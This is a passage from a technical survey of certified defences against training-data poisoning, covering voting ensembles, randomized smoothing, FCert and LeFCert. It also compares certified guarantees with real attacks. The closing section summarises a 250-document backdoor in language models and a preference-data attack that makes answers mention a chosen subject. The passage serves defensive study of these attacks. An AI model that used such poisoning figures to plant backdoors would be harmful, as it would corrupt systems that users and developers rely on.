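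| CIFAR-10 | Change labels | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |
| GTSRB | Change labels | 400 | 176 | 95.8% |

Even a unanimous vote can't certify more changes than half the number of models, so certifying against many changes takes many models, which leaves less data for each. With 3,000 models on MNIST, each trains on about 20 digits and gets half of the test digits right. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, each trains on about 50 photographs and gets 23% of the test photographs right, and the vote gets only 44.5% right.

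Training time is manageable for small networks. Each of the 3,000 MNIST models took about 0.27 minutes to train, or 13.5 hours in total on one graphics processor, and an operator can train them in parallel. Every prediction then requires running all 3,000 models.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that no method could do much better than partition-and-vote. It conjectures that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular input correctly, then no defence using a training set of N examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned points. Partition-and-vote comes within a constant factor of this limit if its models use the most efficient learner. If the conjecture is true, the best way to get larger certificates is to find learners that need fewer examples, which is consistent with the large gain from shared features on CIFAR-10.

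A constant factor still leaves room for improvement. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) holds a second vote between the two leading classes, based on how strongly each model favours one over the other. This raised certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified, by up to 3–4%. On a boosted version of partition-and-vote, the gain was about 12–27%.

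### How many changes does it take to turn one model?

The ordinary certificate assumes that a single poisoned point can change a model's prediction, which is very pessimistic if the model has learned from thousands of examples. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand, and then find the set of models that would let an attacker change the ensemble's prediction with the fewest changed labels.

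Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 and the leading class would lose a tie. An attacker has to switch two of the seven votes to change the result, so the ordinary certificate covers one changed label. If switching any of the seven votes takes at least 40 changed labels, the attacker needs at least 80, and the certificate covers 79.

On CIFAR-10, ten models with this calculation certified up to 26.5% more changed labels, at the median, than 1,000 models with the ordinary certificate, so an operator may not need to split the data into so many parts. But the result applies only to attacks that change labels, and the calculation for a single model is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which are equivalent to simpler kernel methods.

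Exact answers are generally hard to compute. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that finding the smallest successful attack is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, and gives upper and lower limits on its size instead. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* certifies ordinary training, with no vote and no added noise. Its method is sound and complete, meaning it never certifies a vulnerable model and never fails to certify a robust one. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, an earlier exact method of this type could handle only a few hundred training points.

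Another approach follows the training run and calculates how far poisoning could move the model's parameters. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that one such method gives limits so loose that they become useless after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which also certifies the training run, suggests combining this kind of analysis with voting.

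### Adding noise to the training data

*Randomized smoothing* began as a defence against evasion. It adds random noise to a test input many times and takes the most common prediction. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) describes how to add the noise to the training set instead. To protect against changed labels, the method flips each label with a fixed probability, trains a model, and repeats. The final prediction is the majority vote over all possible sets of noisy labels.

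The guarantee works because the noise partly hides the attacker's changes. Suppose there are two classes and each label flips at random with probability 0.4. Each label then keeps its class with probability 0.6 and takes the other with probability 0.4, and an attacker who changes the label only swaps these two probabilities. Changing one label therefore makes any outcome at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely, and changing m labels makes it at most 1.5^m times as likely. If the losing class gets 1% of the vote, nine changed labels can raise its share to at most 38%, so the prediction stays the same. With ten, this simple bound exceeds 50% and no longer guarantees the prediction.

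More noise reduces the effect of each changed label. With a flip probability of 0.45, the same 1% would be safe against 19 changed labels. But more noise also makes the models worse, so the vote is less likely to be that clear.

Rosenfeld's method avoids training thousands of models on noisy labels, which would take far too long. It uses fixed features and a least-squares classifier, whose score for a test point is a weighted sum of the training labels. A formula can then bound the result of the vote without sampling, so the certificate holds with certainty rather than with very high probability.

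In a test on the digits 1 and 7, the method kept a certified accuracy of 75% with 4% of the labels changed, while an undefended network did worse than random guessing. Levine and Feizi report that on all ten digits, the method's accuracy was below 60% even without an attack, and that it couldn't certify most test images against 200 changed labels. On 1s and 7s, a specialised version of their own method certified 95.5% of test images against 5,952 changed labels, nearly half of the 13,007 in the training set. The digits 1 and 7 are probably an unusually easy case, because they look so different that a system can largely separate them without labels.

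Adding noise to the images themselves gives a much weaker guarantee. Levine and Feizi describe a method that guarantees against small changes to existing training images, added up over the whole training set. On two-digit MNIST, the largest reported guarantee covered a total change equivalent to two pixels. The guarantee doesn't cover added images, so it offers no protection against an attacker who shifts a centroid by adding points.

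A smoothing certificate guarantees only that the attacker's changes didn't alter the prediction, which may have been wrong even without them. Rosenfeld argues that this is still the right guarantee for decisions such as granting a loan, where the main concern is whether someone has tampered with the data to force a result.

### Trimming the distances to a few examples

Nearest-centroid classification is used again in *few-shot* learning, where a user has only a handful of labelled examples for each class. A large network trained in advance by someone else turns each example into an embedding, and the standard method, ProtoNet, is a nearest-centroid classifier applied to these embeddings. With five examples per class, one poisoned example contributes a fifth of its class's centroid.

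Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, replace the distance to the average with a trimmed average of distances. For each class, FCert measures how far the test image is from each of the K examples and sorts the distances from d₁ to d_K. It drops the h smallest and the h largest, and averages the rest:

R = (d_{h+1} + … + d_{K−h}) / (K − 2h)

The classifier chooses the class with the smallest R. If an attacker replaces T examples in a class, with T no larger than h, the best way to raise R is to turn the T nearest examples into very distant ones. R then becomes the average of the distances from d_{h+1+T} to d_{K−h+T}, which the defender already knows. The best way to lower R is to turn the T most distant examples into very near ones, which shifts the range of averaged distances down by T places.

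Suppose a test image lies at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the examples of class A and 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 from those of class B. With h = 2, only the middle distance counts, so R is 3 for A and 8 for B. If the attacker replaces one example in each class, R can rise to 4 for A and fall to 7 for B. If the attacker replaces two in each class, the limits are 5 and 6, so the image is still classified as A. Replacing three of the five gives the attacker a majority, and R then has no limit. The certificate therefore covers two poisoned examples in every class.

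FCert avoids a problem that defeats the coordinate-wise median, where small shifts in hundreds of features add up. It reduces each example to a single number before trimming, so an attacker can shift only that number. Wang, Zou and Jia also show that the certificate is tight by constructing an attack that uses one more point than it covers and causes a wrong answer or a tie.

FCert adds almost no computing time. On photographs of birds, it took 0.36 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 0.34 for ProtoNet and 13.9 for bagging with 1,000 models. Without an attack, FCert was about as accurate as the standard methods. In one test with 15 bird species, 15 examples of each and h = 5, its accuracy was 98% without an attack and 94% when an attack replaced four examples in every class. Accuracy fell to 54% with six replaced, one more than the trimming allows for, and to zero with eight, a majority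 of the examples in each class.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) improved on this with LeFCert, which also uses the class names. Networks such as OpenAI's CLIP place images and their descriptions in the same space, so the word "dog" has an embedding too, and an attacker who poisons the example images can't move it. LeFCert combines a test image's distance to the name's embedding with its trimmed distances to the examples. With three poisoned examples, LeFCert had a certified accuracy of 92% on Tiered-ImageNet, a collection of photographs, compared with 70% for FCert. On CIFAR-FS, another collection, it was also more accurate without an attack (98% compared with 88%). LeFCert can certify five test images in under a second.

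Both methods assume that the network producing the embeddings is clean, but CLIP learned from 400 million images and captions collected from the internet. Wang, Zou and Jia leave the case of a compromised network to future work.

### Certified sizes and real attacks

Attacks on larger datasets often use more points than the certificates cover. Lu and colleagues attacked neural networks with three poisoned images for every hundred clean ones, or 1,800 images for MNIST and 1,500 for CIFAR-10. Levine and Feizi's certificates cover 509 images for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10. The gap is wider for language models. Souly and colleagues inserted a backdoor with 250 documents, and guaranteeing protection against that many by a vote would take at least 500 models, each trained on no more than a five-hundredth of the text.

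Voting can help even when the certificate doesn't apply. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, the examples of better and worse answers used to adjust a language model. The attack was meant to insert a chosen subject, such as Starbucks, into the model's answers. It succeeded 9–47% of the time against a single model and 0–3% against a vote of 20 models, although 20 votes can't certify protection against more than ten poisoned examples.

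The certificates also overstate how much an attack could lower overall accuracy. They are calculated for each test image separately, as if the attacker could choose a new set of poisoned points for each one. A real attacker has to choose one set for all of them, and the points that change one prediction may not affect another. Suya and colleagues therefore call the resulting limits loose for this kind of attack. A version of LeFCert that certifies many test images together reached a certified accuracy of 94% on CIFAR-FS with four poisoned examples, compared with 37% for FCert.

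For a detector that keeps learning, a guarantee against a fixed number of points lasts only until the attacker has sent that many. Learning from a finite window of recent data helps, because old attack points eventually drop out. If a web detector learns from all of the latest 1,000 requests, an attacker with 5% of the traffic has about 50 points in the window at any time. Protection against 50 points would take more than 100 detectors that all agreed, and each would have to learn what normal traffic looks like from fewer than ten requests.
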